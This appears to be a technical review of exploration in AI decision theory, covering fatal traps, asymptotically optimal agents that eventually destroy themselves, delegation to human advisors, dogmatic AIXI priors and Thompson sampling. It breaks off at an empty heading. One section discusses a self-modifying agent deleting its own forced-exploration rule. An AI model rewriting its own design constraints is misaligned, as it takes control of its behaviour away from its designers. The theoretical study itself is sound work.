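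Aryal and colleagues report that their agent chooses the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. The agent is a proof of concept for simple problems in which nothing carries over from one decision to the next. Its designers give it a model of the type of environment it is in, and an agent that already has a model of a predictor doesn't need to experiment to learn that others are predicting it.

It is unclear whether this approach would also help in Troll Bridge. When a commenter raised infra-Bayesianism in 2021, Demski thought it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would handle the problem, because they would eventually reject any hypothesis that kept them from crossing. But he doubted that this would show how an agent that reasons logically should think about the bridge. The commenter suggested studying the problem in an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but did not know what the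 result would be.

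## What if a single exploratory action can ruin everything?

In the examples so far, an agent that takes a bad exploratory action loses only one round's payoff, but some mistakes are permanent. *Musings on Exploration* lists three actions that an agent shouldn't try just to see what happens: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when already close to the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits. The post argues that if the world contains traps, meaning outcomes the agent can never recover from, an agent that explores forever is certain to end in catastrophe.

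The post adds that the usual setting for logical inductors hides this danger because it scores each round separately. Suppose a safe action yields 0.9 in every round, while a fatal one yields 1 today and leaves the agent with 0 in every later round, whatever it does. The standard agent compares only today's payoffs, so it takes the fatal action. Scored round by round, it makes no mistakes afterwards, because every action then yields 0. The loss appears only when the payoffs are added up over all rounds.

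### The chance of surviving

Suppose one action is fatal, the agent takes it only when its exploration rule forces it to, and the rule makes an independent random draw in each round. If pₙ is the probability that the rule forces the fatal action in round n, the chance of surviving N rounds is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N).

Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), this product is at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)). If the sum of the probabilities is infinite, the chance of survival tends to zero. If the sum is finite and none of the probabilities is 1, the chance of survival stays above some positive number. But by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the rule then forces the action only finitely many times, even if the action is harmless. The designer has to choose a schedule without knowing whether the action is harmless or ruinous.

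The table shows three schedules. The third column gives the expected number of forced trials if the action turns out to be harmless.

| Chance of forcing the action in round n | Chance of surviving 10,000 rounds if it is fatal | Forced trials in 10,000 rounds if it is harmless | Chance of surviving forever if it is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 10 | 0 |
| 1/n, from round 2 | 0.01% | 8.8 | 0 |
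| 1/n², from round 2 | 50% | 0.64 | 1/2 |

With a rate of 1/n, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N, which cancels to 1/N and tends to zero. With a rate of 1/n², the product is (N + 1)/(2N), which tends to one half. An agent exploring at the 1/n² rate has an even chance of surviving only because it has an even chance of never trying the action. If the action were the best one available, the agent would be just as likely never to discover that.

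Spreading exploration over more actions only delays ruin. If the agent explores at rate 1/n and picks evenly among ten actions, one of them fatal, it has about a 26% chance of surviving a million rounds and a 7% chance of surviving a trillion. Density-zero exploration doesn't help either, because its exploration probabilities still sum to infinity. An agent that uses a logical inductor makes no random draws, but it is guaranteed to take every action infinitely often, so it will eventually take a fatal one if one is available.

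A better rule for when to explore can't solve the problem if the agent has no idea which action is fatal. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. The agent gets a reward of 1 each round as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, the reward is 0 forever after. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in until it acts, so any rule has at least a 50% chance of ruin in one of them. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and not counting the lasting damage from earlier ones. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for the second approach, if they must work in a general enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

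### Asymptotic optimality and destruction

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general result. The agent goes through one endless sequence of actions, observations and rewards, with no restarts. The environment can be any whose probabilities a program can compute. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, so a value of 1 means maximal reward from now on.

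An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy tends with probability 1 to the value of the best policy available from its current position. This standard is modest because it doesn't penalize the agent for getting into a bad position. Cohen and colleagues point out that once an agent is in a trap, it is acting optimally. A standard that compared the agent with the best policy from the start would be harder to meet.

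The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: no course of action has a value approaching 1, so the agent can't get near-maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or lose access to it.

An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a particular computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, then either the agent is eventually destroyed or, after some point, it has no recognisable opportunity to run even an ε risk of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A person can do serious harm with a pen, so removing every means of self-destruction would also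 remove most ordinary abilities. The label doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself anyway.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything:

1. Suppose that, in some recurring situation, the agent follows a certain policy only finitely many times.
2. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until the agent follows that policy once more, and then gives maximal reward forever.
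3. The agent never makes that further attempt, so everything it sees is equally consistent with both environments.
4. In the imaginary environment, the agent keeps passing up a value of 1 for something worse, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.

An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore follow every computable policy infinitely often, for any fixed number of steps, in every recurring situation that a program can recognise. If one of these policies has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving m attempts is at most (1 − ε)^m, which tends to zero. If ε is 1%, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most about 0.004%. Lai and Robbins' proof also relies on an imaginary alternative that the agent could rule out only by trying again.

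Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. They also find that three known asymptotically optimal agents try everything, even without the No Heaven assumption. One of them uses Thompson sampling, which has no separate exploration step for a troll to punish but still leads the agent into traps.

In *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a forum post about the paper, one of Hutter's co-authors concludes that exploration isn't safe, so an agent should have a trusted person do it instead. A reader objected that the theorem covers agents that must succeed in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that people are confident this won't happen, so they needn't explore so exhaustively. The co-author agreed that a person could follow the best policy for the real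 world without such exploration, but said we also face more realistic kinds of uncertainty, which force us either to give up some knowledge or to risk destruction.

Another commenter thought that some exploration could be safe. Someone who tries an unfamiliar food doesn't know whether it will taste good but can be quite sure that it isn't poisonous. This kind of exploration requires a model of the world that is already good enough to distinguish harmless uncertainty from dangerous uncertainty. The theorem's agent can't rely on such a model because it has to allow for every computable environment. The commenter is right that this breadth drives the result, but a narrower guarantee leaves some questions open. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

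Wei Dai asked why the paper recommended more work on "parenting" artificial agents instead of replacing asymptotic optimality with Bayesian optimality. A Bayesian agent explores only if it expects exploring to be worthwhile. The co-author answered that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its initial beliefs, so nothing ensures that it balances learning against safety correctly. A mentor could guide the agent towards situations where learning and safety conflict less.

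### Letting an advisor take the risky steps

*Musings on Exploration* also recommends such help, at least early on. It suggests letting a human choose whenever the agent suspects an irreversible trap, and refers to Kosoy's work on agents that can delegate.

Kosoy's earlier forum post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example. One action leads into a trap, another gives a reward of 0 and a third gives a reward of 1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. An advisor does know, and it almost never takes the trap action. It takes the best action slightly more often than the one with reward 0, so on its own it gets only about half of the available reward. The agent can do better by letting the advisor act for a while, noting which action it takes most often, and then taking that action forever. The post makes demanding assumptions about the advisor, which must take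 better actions with higher probability and become more careful as the planning horizon grows.

The 2019 paper asks less of the advisor. It must be "sane", which means two things:

- It never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run.
- In every state, it takes an action that is best in the long run with a probability of more than ε.

Otherwise it can waste as much time as it likes. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves, and the environment has finitely many states and actions. The agent then proceeds as follows:

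1. At the start of each block of rounds, it draws a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and adopts the best policy under it.
2. Before taking an action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would sometimes take that action in the current state. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it.
3. If any hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action, the agent delegates. The advisor acts, and the agent watches.
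4. The agent updates its beliefs and deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The agent doesn't need to delegate often, because it learns something each time. Under some hypothesis, the advisor never takes the action in question, while under the one the agent has drawn, the advisor takes it more than ε of the time, so the advisor's choice helps distinguish the two. With N equally likely hypotheses, Kosoy measures the total amount to learn as ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most (ln N)/(ηε), up to a constant.

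As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the check in step 2 keeps the agent out of traps. Step 4 might delete that hypothesis, but Kosoy shows that the probability of this is at most η(N − 1). With ten hypotheses and η at 0.001, it is at most 0.9%. If the advisor also takes the best action at least 10% of the time, the upper bound on delegations in the proof is about 60,000. Halving η halves the bound on the risk but doubles the bound on delegations.

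Kosoy's regret bound compares the agent with the best policy from the very start, so the loss from falling into a trap counts in full. If the designer chooses η and the block length to suit a planning horizon of h rounds, total regret grows at most in proportion to h^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most in proportion to h^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer multiplies the bound on regret by 1,000 and the bound on delegations by 10, so the bound on regret per round falls to a tenth.

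This is consistent with the survival calculation, which concerned a single schedule that runs forever. A reader of the earlier post asked how regret could stay low if the advisor, and so the agent, always had some chance of falling into a trap. Kosoy replied that a fixed policy with a fixed chance of ruin would lose an amount proportional to the horizon. But the agent and advisor in that post use different policies for different horizons, and their chance of ruin shrinks as the horizon grows. The later algorithm similarly needs a new η for each horizon, so it has no guarantee if it keeps running with its old settings.

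The bound is also weak at moderate horizons. It includes a factor that grows roughly as N^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor that takes the best action 10% of the time, the bound is trivial until the horizon exceeds about 32 million rounds, even if we set the proof's unspecified constant to 1.

### How much the advisor has to know

The main weakness is the assumption that the advisor never enters a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the post that introduced the weaker requirement, concedes that this assumption is still unrealistic for humans. The assumption also makes the theory unsuitable for studying how AI could help prevent catastrophes, because the advisor can already avoid all of them. Even a sensible advisor might be safe only in familiar surroundings. If the agent has half built a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand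 reactors may not know which next step is safe.

A sane advisor isn't enough in every environment either. Suppose the agent can press a or b any number of times before it commits by pressing c. Rewards arrive only after c, and only for as long as the agent waited before pressing it. In one world, rewards are more frequent if a larger share of the earlier presses were a's, and in the other, if a larger share were b's. One wrong press loses about one round's reward, so a sane advisor may choose between a and b by tossing a coin, provided it presses c at the right time. The agent then can't learn which world it is in until it has pressed c, when it is too late to change the earlier presses. The small losses add up to a large, irreversible one, although the advisor never takes a disastrous action.

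Cohen and colleagues allow for any computable environment by settling for a weaker guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, lets a mentor act with a probability that depends on how much Mentee expects to learn by watching. There is only a finite amount to learn, so this probability tends to zero. They prove that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor if rewards beyond some bounded horizon count for little.

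In the experiments, Mentee moved around a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. This was an easy test of safety because the mentor knew every trap. The safety guarantee is also limited, because although Mentee explores only through its mentor, it could still destroy itself when acting on its own if it generalised badly from what it had seen.

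Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often an agent needs to ask a mentor for help. The agent's objective is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds, which is the product of its chances in each round, as in the survival calculation. They show that, in general, any algorithm either queries the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both tend to zero as the horizon grows, provided the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard setting, where no mistake is fatal.

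*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that total regret, not just regret per round, must tend to zero as the horizon lengthens. This is far stricter than the target in a bandit problem, where total regret can grow slowly. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe in each round. The agent's regret per round is tiny, but it has only a 37% chance of surviving a million rounds.

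### Would an agent keep its exploration rule?

*Musings on Exploration* predicts that an agent able to rewrite its own code would delete a forced exploration rule, because exploring could be catastrophic. Its example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. AIXI already explores whenever it expects the information to be worth more than the reward given up to get it, so by its own beliefs, any additional forced exploration would lower its expected reward.

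A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent would keep an exploration rule if it could recognise that the rule was useful. The chicken rule is the clearest example. A proof-based agent could see that deleting the rule would leave it unable to reason about the actions it doesn't take. Keeping the rule also does no harm, because the rule never has to force an action, although the agent can't know that it never will.

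The commenter compared this choice to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full, so the agent's response to a full box helps determine whether it ever sees one. Similarly, how a proof-based agent would respond to a proof about its own action affects what it can prove when no such proof exists. The commenter thought it somewhat plausible that an agent could base its reasoning on the chicken rule and still decide, for sensible reasons, to suspend the rule at a troll's bridge.

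The commenter extended the argument to forced exploration, but cautioned that conclusions about the chicken rule may not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Theories of which rules a self-modifying agent would keep depend heavily on Löb's theorem, which no longer holds if we replace "provable" with "at least 95% probable".

A more basic difference is that forced exploration has a real downside. In the first round of the 5-and-10 problem, before the wealthy trader has lost any money, the exploring agent wrongly estimates that taking the 10 gives a payoff of 0. Taking the 5 yields 0.5, since payoffs are the amount taken divided by ten. At an exploration rate of 1%, the agent expects the rule to force about 10,000 trials of the 10 in a million rounds. It expects each trial to lose 0.5, for a total of 5,000 units of payoff, and to reveal nothing new, so it would delete the rule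 and take the 5 forever. The commenter's condition fails here because the rule is useful but the agent can't recognise this. An agent that correctly believed an action to be fatal would rightly delete the rule for the same reason. Neither agent can check its estimate without taking the action, unless it can learn from someone else or from evidence elsewhere in the world.

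## Could an agent explore only when the information is worth it?

An agent that plans over many rounds can explore without a rule that forces it to. The value of information is how much an action's result is expected to improve later decisions. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis about the world and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. It looks for the plan with the highest expected total reward, and one candidate is "try the new lever, and keep pulling it only if the reward is high enough". The expected total reward of that plan already includes the value of the information gained by trying the lever.

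Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever also gives the same reward every time, but the agent assigns a 10% probability to that reward being 1 and 90% to its being 0. Trying the second lever lowers the expected reward for that round from 0.5 to 0.1, a loss of 0.4. But one trial reveals the second lever's reward, and there is a 10% chance that the agent can then get 0.5 more in every later round. The information is therefore worth an expected 0.05 for each round that remains after the trial.

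| Total rounds | Cost of a trial in the first round | Value of the information | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 4.95 | 4.55 |

In general, if the agent assigns probability p to the good case, the trial is worthwhile when there are more than 1/p − 1 rounds. For example, a probability of one in a thousand requires more than 999 rounds. If p is zero, the trial isn't worthwhile for any number of rounds.

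An agent that lives forever may still have a short horizon in this sense if it discounts the future. With a discount factor γ, a reward k rounds from now is multiplied by γᵏ. In the example, trying the lever is worthwhile only if γ is above 8/9, so an agent with γ = 0.8 never tries it.

AIXI explores only when the information is worth it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as solving the trade-off between exploring and exploiting "automatically, or rather, implicitly". *Musings on Exploration* aims to bring this to decision theory for logical inductors, so that an agent would explore only to improve its later decisions, and only if it believed the action wasn't a trap.

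### Giving up on the better lever

A Bayesian agent may also experiment for a while and then be right to stop even though its conclusion is wrong. Suppose the known lever still pays 0.5 every time, but the new one pays 1 in either 60% or 40% of rounds, and the agent considers the two rates equally likely. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. With γ = 0.99, the best plan is to start with the new lever and abandon it once failures outnumber successes by six.

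By then the agent assigns only an 8% probability to the new lever being better, so the possible gain no longer justifies another trial. It never goes back, because pulling the known lever tells it nothing about the other. If the new lever really is better, the chance that the agent abandons it is (2/3)⁶, or about 8.8%. With γ = 0.999, the agent keeps trying until failures outnumber successes by eleven, and the chance falls to about 1.2%. This chance stays above zero for any discount factor below 1.

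In a 1974 paper, the economist Michael Rothschild considered a shop that can charge either of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. He showed that a shop that experiments optimally still has a positive chance of settling forever on the less profitable price, an outcome economists call incomplete learning.

In the bandit literature, rules that keep trying every lever are designed to find the best one in every bandit of some class. A Bayesian agent only has to do well on average over its prior, with later rewards discounted, so Bayesian rationality doesn't require it to explore infinitely often.

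Searching for the best lever can even be a waste. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a bandit in which the first lever gives a reward of slightly less than 1, one of n others gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. If n is 1,000 and the first lever gives 0.999, an agent that always pulls it loses 1 unit of reward in 1,000 rounds, while an agent that searches for the perfect lever loses about 500.

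### A prior that rules out every experiment

Everything now depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky or malicious choice can stop AIXI from ever experimenting. AIXI's beliefs are a weighted average ξ of all computable environments, in which simpler environments usually have more weight. The construction modifies this average:

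1. Choose any policy π that a program could follow, such as "always take the 5".
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates.
3. Choose a small positive number ε and replace AIXI's beliefs with ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

After rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε). While the agent follows π, both predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change these weights.

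If the agent deviates, only the ξ part offers any reward. Values lie between 0 and 1, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the value of following π under ξ exceeds ε, the agent's only optimal action is to follow π. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to ruin, and it values deviating at no more than 0.0099. It will take the 5 forever, for a payoff of 0.5, and it would also stick to a policy worth only 0.02.

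Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It still gives every computable environment a positive probability, so it is a universal prior, just as the original was. Choosing it amounts to choosing a different universal Turing machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure how simple an environment is.

In pure prediction, the choice of language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, because the predictor sees each outcome and can correct itself. AIXI similarly learns the true value of its own policy, but it may never learn the value of actions it doesn't take. *Musings on Exploration* compares this failure to the trader that locks an agent into a bad action.

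A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right. It then averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

These priors undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent. The Legg–Hutter score measures intelligence as an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI gets the highest possible score if its prior uses the same weights as the test. But Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test with different weights. They also prove that every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under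 some choice of weights.

A second claim, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, is true, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that, once the two first differ in a suitable way, gives a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's action and 0 forever for the rival's. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its behaviour depends on the choice of universal machine.

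This problem does not arise in some settings. An agent that cares only about the next reward predicts sequences well, because the possibility of later ruin does not affect its choices. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if it can always get from any state to any other and its horizon grows without limit.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that dogmatic beliefs are unlikely to matter much in practice. A world with an extra law that punishes one action takes more bits to describe than a world without it. If the law takes 20 extra bits, the punishing world starts out about a million times less likely, so an agent would still try the action if it otherwise expected the action to raise future reward by more than about a millionth. An agent can also learn about a risky action without taking it. Smaller nuclear tests and modelling show that firing a full arsenal would be dangerous, and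 experiments at lower energies might show whether a huge particle accelerator could destroy the vacuum.

This defence assumes a sensible language for measuring simplicity, and Leike and Hutter find no principled way to choose one. Requiring short translations to and from some reference language would not exclude the dogmatic machine when its policy π is simple. With ε = 0.01, a program for the original machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Translating in the other direction mainly requires a description of π and ε, which is short for a simple policy. The requirement would also move the problem to the choice of reference language.

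A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* worried instead that some simple hypotheses describe a world that behaves normally until a critical moment and then turns manipulative, so the agent cannot foresee the change from earlier evidence. The commenter proposed delegating the decision at those moments.

### Acting on one sampled world

Thompson sampling, which has no separate exploration rule for a troll to target, uses the same Bayesian beliefs but doesn't average over them when it chooses. The version that Leike and colleagues study repeats two steps:

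1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities given by current beliefs.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draw again.

The effective horizon is the number of rounds that covers all but a small fraction of the total weight the agent gives to future rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a fraction of 1%, it is 459 rounds. The fraction shrinks towards zero over time. The agent therefore gives each plan enough time to produce most of its predicted reward.

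In the first example, the agent gives a 10% probability to the second lever paying 1, so it draws that hypothesis 10% of the time and pulls the lever. It would do this even with γ = 0.8, although the expected loss would then exceed the value of the information. The chance that it still hasn't tried the lever after 50 draws is about 0.5%. A hypothesis that favours an untried action keeps its probability until the agent tests it, so the agent can still draw it.

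A dogmatic prior only delays this agent. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ξ part, and some of those environments favour a different policy. If the agent follows such a policy and still receives rewards, it learns that the threat of ruin was false.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. From wherever the agent then finds itself, the expected gap between the value of the best policy and the value of its own tends to zero. The proof assumes finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and a countable list of environments that includes the true one. In outline, it goes like this:

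1. In the long run, the hypotheses that keep any substantial probability agree about what the agent will see.
2. The agent has a real chance of drawing each of these hypotheses, so they must also agree about the results of following each other's best policies.
3. Suppose the agent draws hypothesis R. R is then nearly right about the reward from the truly best policy, and it predicts at least as much from its own favourite.
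4. R is nearly right about its favourite too, so that policy is nearly as good as the truly best one.

The guarantee allows infinitely many mistakes, as long as their probability tends to zero. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per round, while a detour takes two steps and gives no reward. For every date, there is a hypothesis that the detour starts leading to a higher reward on that date. This never happens in the true environment, but the agent has to keep checking. With γ = 0.9, each time the agent takes the first step of the detour, its policy is worth at least 0.045 less than the best one available.

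Leike and colleagues also prove that the average regret per round tends to zero, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. This means that an agent that had behaved as badly as possible for a long time could still regain nearly all the value by switching to the best policy. The horizon must also grow more slowly than time. If it doesn't grow at all, as with a fixed γ, the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery. They suggest a discount function that gives round t a weight of e^(−√t)/√t. With a 1% cut-off, the horizon is about 940 rounds at round 10,000 and about 9,200 at round one million.

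These results don't establish how quickly the agent learns, and asymptotic optimality gives it no reason to avoid traps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem of dogmatic priors and still names Thompson sampling as one way to alleviate it.

### Whether a trap exists depends on how beliefs are divided

The commenter on *Musings on Exploration* who raised the worry about manipulative hypotheses also argued that whether something counts as a trap depends partly on how the agent's uncertainty is represented. Suppose action A has a 70% chance of leading to permanent bliss and a 30% chance of permanent misery, while action B has a 50% chance of each. If these are the chances of random outcomes within a single hypothesis, A is clearly better and there is nothing to learn.

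But the same beliefs could be a mixture of worlds in which the outcome of each action is already fixed. If the two outcomes are independent, the worlds are:

| World | Probability | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Only A leads to bliss | 35% | A |
| Only B leads to bliss | 15% | B |
| Both lead to bliss | 35% | Either |
| Both lead to misery | 15% | Either |

There is now a trap, because choosing A is an irreversible mistake in the second world and choosing B is one in the first, so no policy can guarantee low regret in both. A Bayesian agent still chooses A, because its choice depends only on its expectations averaged over the worlds, and these are the same as before.

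Thompson sampling does depend on the division. With the single chancy hypothesis, it always takes A and has a 70% chance of bliss. With the four fixed worlds, and ties broken by a coin toss, it takes A only 60% of the time, and its chance of bliss falls to 62%.

The commenter gave quantum physics as a more realistic case. Suppose quantum events look random but a deeper theory could predict them. A gamble that is sensible for an agent who knows only quantum theory might look suicidal to one who knows the deeper theory. The commenter concluded that nobody can realistically design an agent that is almost certain to handle every trap, but that it makes sense to aim for one that is optimal by our current beliefs. Such an agent is not guaranteed to do well whichever hypothesis is true, and the theorems requiring endless exploration assume that guarantee.

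Researchers still use Thompson sampling partly because Bayes-optimal planning is harder to compute. A Bayes-optimal agent has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. With two actions and two possible results per round, ten rounds can go 4¹⁰ ways, about a million. A Thompson-sampling agent only has to find the best policy for the one fully specified world it sampled. The same commenter thought that with finitely many hypotheses, each with finitely many states, Thompson sampling takes polynomial time and Bayes-optimal planning doesn't, but wasn't completely sure about Bayes-optimal planning.

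### Why logical inductors can't simply copy this

The standard agent in logical inductor decision theory places no value on information because it scores each round separately. In the first two-lever example, it would expect 0.5 from the first lever and 0.1 from the second, so it would never try the second. Over a million rounds, a Bayesian agent would expect to gain nearly 50,000 units by trying the second lever once.

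We could redefine the payoff to include rewards from later rounds, but this wouldn't remove the wealthy trader. The trader could bet that taking the 10 leads to a total of 0 from then on. If the agent never takes the 10, that contract is void like the others, and the trader keeps its money. The agent would have the same problem as AIXI with a dogmatic prior.

Thompson sampling doesn't transfer easily either, because a logical inductor has no fixed prior over complete hypotheses. A trader may bet on only a few sentences, so the agent can't draw a trader at random and follow the best policy for the world it describes. Prices also change when the deductive process proves something, even without new observations, whereas Bayesian planning relies on a prior that changes only when observations arrive.

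AIQI, an agent introduced in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), is closer to the logical inductor setting and goes back to forced exploration. It has no model of its environment. It predicts its own discounted future reward for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random at a fixed rate. Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, the gap between its value and the best available eventually stays within any chosen tolerance. They cite an earlier result that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can achieve this for a tolerance below 1/4.

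The exploration rate in their theorem can be at most a tenth of the tolerance times (1 − γ). With a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is one round in 10,000. At these values the agent has to predict its reward over the next 917 rounds, so feedback arrives late, and the proof has to space out the predictions the agent learns from. The theorem also requires the agent's set of candidate predictors to include the correct one, and which predictor is correct depends on the agent's own behaviour.

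A Bayesian agent has the same problem when its world contains other agents who are reasoning about it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. The paper builds a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that class.

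Wyeth and colleagues show that in a repeated game where each player knows their own payoffs and sees every move, purely Bayesian players need no artificial exploration to come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain much by changing strategy alone. But in other settings, a player may believe that exploring is too dangerous, and for unknown games the proof uses Thompson sampling instead. A player who knows the payoffs never has to take the 10 to find out what it pays, but a logically uncertain agent may not have had time to work that out.

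Letting an agent model its own actions causes further problems. AIXI normally treats its actions as free choices, separate from the world it predicts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant that predicts its actions and observations together, as a logical inductor does. They set out to prove that AIXI fails in the ways critics expect when it is part of its own environment.

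## Can optimism about untried options replace random exploration?

An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable account of the world that its experience hasn't yet ruled out. It gets what it hoped for if the account is right and usually finds out if the account is wrong, because acting on an account tests it. The agent therefore tries new options without needing a rule that forces it to or working out what the information would be worth.

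In the earlier example, one lever always pays 0.5 and the other pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. A Bayesian agent tries the second lever only if the good case is likely enough for the number of rounds left. An optimistic agent tries it straight away and, if it gets 0, switches to the first lever for good. A dogmatic prior can't trap the optimistic agent, because that agent considers only whether a hypothesis is still possible, not how likely it is.

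An optimistic agent can be disappointed only a limited number of times if it has a finite list of hypotheses, one of them true, and each assigns every option a fixed payoff. Every payoff lower than the agent hoped for rules out at least one hypothesis, so an agent with ten hypotheses can be disappointed at most nine times. For an agent that reasons about its own program, it is harder to say what a hypothesis is and what refutes it.

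### Asymptotic decision theory

Researchers working on logical inductors developed asymptotic decision theory (ADT) in late 2016. Its accounts of the world are embedders. An embedder is a function that takes a way of choosing as its input and returns the payoff that this way of choosing would get. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, a critique on a research forum, divides the theory into an algorithm that finds the best strategy for a given embedder and another that decides which embedder to use. The designer supplies a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies, such as "always take the 5". In each round, the agent does the following:

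1. It plugs itself into each embedder and compares the resulting payoff with the payoff it expects in reality. If the two differ by more than a small tolerance δ, it ignores that embedder for the round. This step is the reality filter.
2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the strategy with the highest payoff.
3. It picks the embedder that offers the highest payoff of all, and plays that embedder's best strategy.

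Every payoff it compares is an expected value from the market's prices. The tolerance shrinks towards zero over time, and the market receives each round's actual payoff before the next round.

In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the list contains two embedders, Generous and Gloomy. Both return 0.5 for taking the 5. For taking the 10, Generous correctly returns 1 and Gloomy returns 0. As long as the agent takes the 5, both predict its payoff correctly, so both pass the filter. Generous's highest prediction is 1 and Gloomy's is 0.5, so the agent uses Generous and takes the 10. It gets 1 where Gloomy predicted 0, so the filter removes Gloomy.

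The wealthy trader can't prevent this, because "Generous returns 1 for 'always take the 10'" is a statement about a function's output, and the deductive process settles it whatever the agent does. A trader that kept pricing it as false would lose money. The agent can therefore get an accurate estimate for the 10 without taking it, which is why ADT has no exploration rule. But the estimate describes the embedder rather than the world, so the agent depends on someone having put the right embedder on the list.

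Suppose the 10 actually pays nothing. The agent takes it, gets 0, and the filter removes Generous. If the agent then took the 5 for certain, Generous would predict the agent's payoff correctly, pass the filter and offer 1 again, so the agent can't settle on either option. Let p be the market's probability that the agent takes the 10. Generous overestimates the agent's payoff by p, so it fails the filter only when p is above about δ. By the same reasoning as for the agent that explores by predicting itself, p should settle near δ.

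ADT would therefore keep returning to a bad option, at a rate that tends to zero, although no rule requires it to. This may be why *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* classifies ADT as an ε-exploration approach.

### A predictor weaker than the agent

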